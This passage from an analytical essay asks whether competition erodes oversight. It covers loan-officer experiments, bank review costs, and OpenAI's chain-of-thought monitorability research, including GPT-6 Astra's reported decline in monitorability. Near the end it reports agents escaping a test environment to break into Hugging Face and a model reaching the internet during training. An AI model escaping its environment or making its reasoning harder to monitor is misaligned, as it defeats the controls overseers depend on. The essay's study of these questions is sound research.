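When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared, so the participants weren't just trying to save time. Those who learned that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk rating were 7.4 percentage points more likely to switch to an equal split. An explanation could therefore cost a profit-minded loan officer money by making it harder to choose the safer borrower with a clear conscience.

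The two-firm game leaves out this motive because it treats explanation only as an expense. Making explanations cheaper wouldn't help a lender whose staff would rather not read them. The lender could instead give the explanations to an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on repayment. Reputation may also help. Other people in the experiment penalized participants who accepted biased recommendations, and the penalties were 51% higher if the participant had chosen not to find out about the bias.

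The experiment didn't include any rival lenders, and a $1 bonus is a poor stand-in for the career incentives of a banker. More than half of participants skipped the explanation overall, and linking pay to repayment accounted for only about nine percentage points of that. Some people may also have undervalued explanations. In a second experiment, participants offered 25.6% less for one after they had received private information that made it more useful. A short tutorial on how to combine the two raised their offers by 23.7%.

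### What a bank would save

People who argue for dropping human review often cite a figure from the consulting firm McKinsey. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a column by an executive at the database company MongoDB, says McKinsey "found" that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs.

The original source, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, is less precise. It gives the range for agents that perform a customer-service task in banking, and says that token costs "frequently" account for 20 to 25%. It doesn't name a bank or explain how McKinsey got either number. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight makes up less than 70 to 75% of the total cost.

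McKinsey's other examples give a rough idea of the money involved. One agent that helps new customers open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year for 2,500 customers, and $15,000 to $20,000 for twice as many. The extra 2,500 customers therefore cost about $5,000, or $2 each. In another example, opening an account takes five to seven agents. If each of six agents has the same variable cost, and oversight makes up 72.5% of it, then:

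> saving from dropping oversight = 6 agents × $2 × 72.5% = about $9 per new customer

McKinsey estimates that automating the whole process can cut the cost per customer from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight. A bank that automates and keeps its reviewers should therefore spend much less per customer than one that doesn't automate. It would still spend about $9 more per account than a rival that automates without reviewers. At a million new accounts a year, a manager would notice the extra $9 million, though a few serious mistakes could cancel out much of the saving from removing reviewers. The $9 figure combines numbers from different examples, so the real saving could easily be half or twice as much.

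McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need review, and to simplify the reviews that remain. This advice isn't evidence that banks have done so, but if several competing banks follow it, review could decline across the industry even if none of them had lost a customer to a cheaper rival.

Reviewers can also earn money for a firm. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025) examines a lender to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when a decision depended on soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to enter on a form. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's, or when the task strained their ability to process information. A lender under competitive pressure would therefore have reason to keep officers on the loans where their judgement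 adds the most profit and remove them from the others. It might still remove reviewers who mainly protect applicants.

Regulators can limit how much explanation and review competition removes. According to The Business Times, the Monetary Authority of Singapore urges financial institutions to match their controls to the risk, which lets a bank review less where an AI agent only assembles documents. In the United States, lenders have competed for decades while sending the credit notices that the law requires. This suggests that short explanations can survive competition when every firm must provide them, but it doesn't show whether firms would provide them voluntarily.

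To isolate the effect of competition, a researcher could follow similar banks before and after a cheaper rival enters some of their markets and measure what share of refusals a person still reads. None of these studies does that, so the competitive argument's central claim, that firms drop review because they would otherwise lose business, remains plausible but largely untested.

### The monitorability tax

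AI developers have to decide how much performance to give up to keep their models' written reasoning, called a chain of thought, readable. A second model, the monitor, can check this reasoning for signs of cheating or other bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a programming task. In almost all of its tests, monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only the model's actions and answers.

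OpenAI scores monitorability with a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms. For a monitor that looks for bad behaviour, the basic calculation is:

> score = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything catches all bad behaviour but scores zero. A monitor that catches 90% of bad behaviour and flags 10% of harmless behaviour scores 81%.

The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, covers 13 such evaluations. To see how size affects the score, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training computation as the smallest. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation to produce an answer. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability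 the monitorability tax.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had used the term earlier in 2025 for a related trade-off. Developers could improve a model by directly rewarding what it writes in its reasoning, but that may make the reasoning a less reliable record. Baker and colleagues suggested that developers might have to give up some of that improvement to keep the reasoning useful.

Suppose a developer can answer a million questions with a large model that costs €0.01 per answer and gets 90% right, or with a smaller model whose reasoning is easier to read but that costs €0.02 per answer and gets 88% right. Choosing the smaller model costs an extra €10,000 and produces 20,000 more wrong answers. A competitor that uses the large model can sell a cheaper and more accurate service, and its customers may not know that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. The developers are in much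 the same position as the firms in the two-firm game.

The true size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming. It also didn't count the longer wait for an answer, which customers would notice.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But in September, when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it reported in the model card "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI also reported that, in its tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

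OpenAI had changed Astra's basic design. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that the new design lets a model do more internal computation before it writes each piece of its reasoning. This seems to make models more capable, but less of their thinking may appear in the text.

Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, warned that "even if OpenAI doesn’t go further", others might. He urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to help create an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. This is the usual argument about competition, with a common rule as the remedy, but it is a prediction about what rivals will do.

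A newer OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), gives more support to a technical explanation. It measures how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how much control it has over what it writes. Better initial training and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, although it calls both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability.

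In December 2025, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning in two training runs. The later study used different measures, so it doesn't directly contradict that result, but OpenAI has become more pessimistic.

A developer without competitors would face the same technical problem, but it could more easily keep an older design or wait for a better monitor because its customers couldn't switch to a rival. Competition can therefore make developers less willing to accept the tradeoffs of keeping models monitorable, even if it didn't create those tradeoffs. OpenAI's tests show that monitorability fell, but they can't show whether OpenAI would have accepted the loss without rivals.

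Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about keeping AI reasoning readable. The company said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, co-wrote the November study based on work he did while at OpenAI. Because the reasons are disputed, the dismissals aren't good evidence that competition silenced anyone. Understanding AI makes the more modest point that the remaining employees may now hesitate to object.

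### Reasoning that customers can't see

The clearest evidence that competition reduces explanation comes from limits on who may read a model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text. Its reasons included "competitive advantage", the user's experience, and the possibility of monitoring the raw text.

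The commercial worry is that a rival can collect enough of a model's reasoning to train its own model to imitate it, which costs much less than developing the skill from scratch. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training smaller models on text from its own reasoning model, R1.

Developers can still read the reasoning they hide, so OpenAI can monitor its own models, but customers and outside researchers can't check the text themselves. When OpenAI compared its models with other companies' in December 2025, it used three that gave access to their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. A buyer comparing two models with hidden reasoning has to rely largely on what their developers publish.

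That also makes it harder for the market to reward readable reasoning, because customers may not be able to tell which models have it when every developer shows only a summary. Developers could protect their secrets and still allow some checking by giving the raw text to an independent auditor. Customers also lose less than it may seem, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

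### Developers that paid for more oversight

Competition hasn't stopped developers from spending on oversight. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as its employees' use of Codex. Software looks for suspicious patterns inside the model, other models check its reasoning and use of tools, and the system alerts a person if it finds a problem that may need human attention.

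OpenAI tested this system on recordings of an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was an easier test than a new incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. In September, though, when a model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

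Developers have also accepted delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training that summer, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training. These pauses suggest that losing two weeks to a rival is not disastrous. But both companies acted after security incidents, when continuing as before could also have harmed them. And because both slowed down in the same summer, each lost less ground to the other than it would have alone.

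The companies' statements about readable reasoning are weaker evidence than the pauses, because a company gives up less by making a statement than by pausing. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile". OpenAI still describes preserving it as a core goal of its research. It released Astra anyway, though it also published the unfavourable test results, which customers couldn't easily have obtained themselves.

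OpenAI has also released most of its test data and the code for calculating the monitorability score. This may be more effective than a promise, because competitors can measure their own models in the same way, and a regulator or large customer could ask them for the results. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination rather than voluntary action alone, which makes sense if Pachocki thinks one company can't slow down for long on its own.

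Extra training may reduce the tax. In December, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reported on an added stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. Developers would have little reason to skip this stage if it added almost nothing to the cost of training and left the model as capable as before. It would be especially useful to know whether it also works on architectures like Astra's, which can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

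### Telling the causes apart

The possible causes lead to different predictions, although several may operate in the same firm:

| Main cause | What should happen | Case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Oversight falls most where there are many rivals, and recovers when a rule binds them all | OpenAI's decision to hide raw reasoning |
| Targets inside an organisation | Review falls when managers reward output, even without rivals | Robodebt |
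| Convenience | People skip review or explanations even when they gain no money by it | Participants with fixed pay in the lending experiment |
| Technical difficulty | Reasoning becomes less readable in better models, whoever builds them | OpenAI's November study |

The software company that doubled its output could belong in any of the first three rows, so it can't settle the question. Comparing it with a company that has the same AI tools but no output target would help separate the effect of the target from that of convenience. Comparing companies that have many rivals with companies that have few would help identify the effect of competition.

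Some of the evidence on AI developers may arrive soon. Kokotajlo's warning will look better founded if other companies adopt designs like Astra's, monitorability falls in their models too, and they stop publishing the results. If a developer keeps its model's reasoning readable and large customers choose the model for that reason, competition could start to favour oversight.
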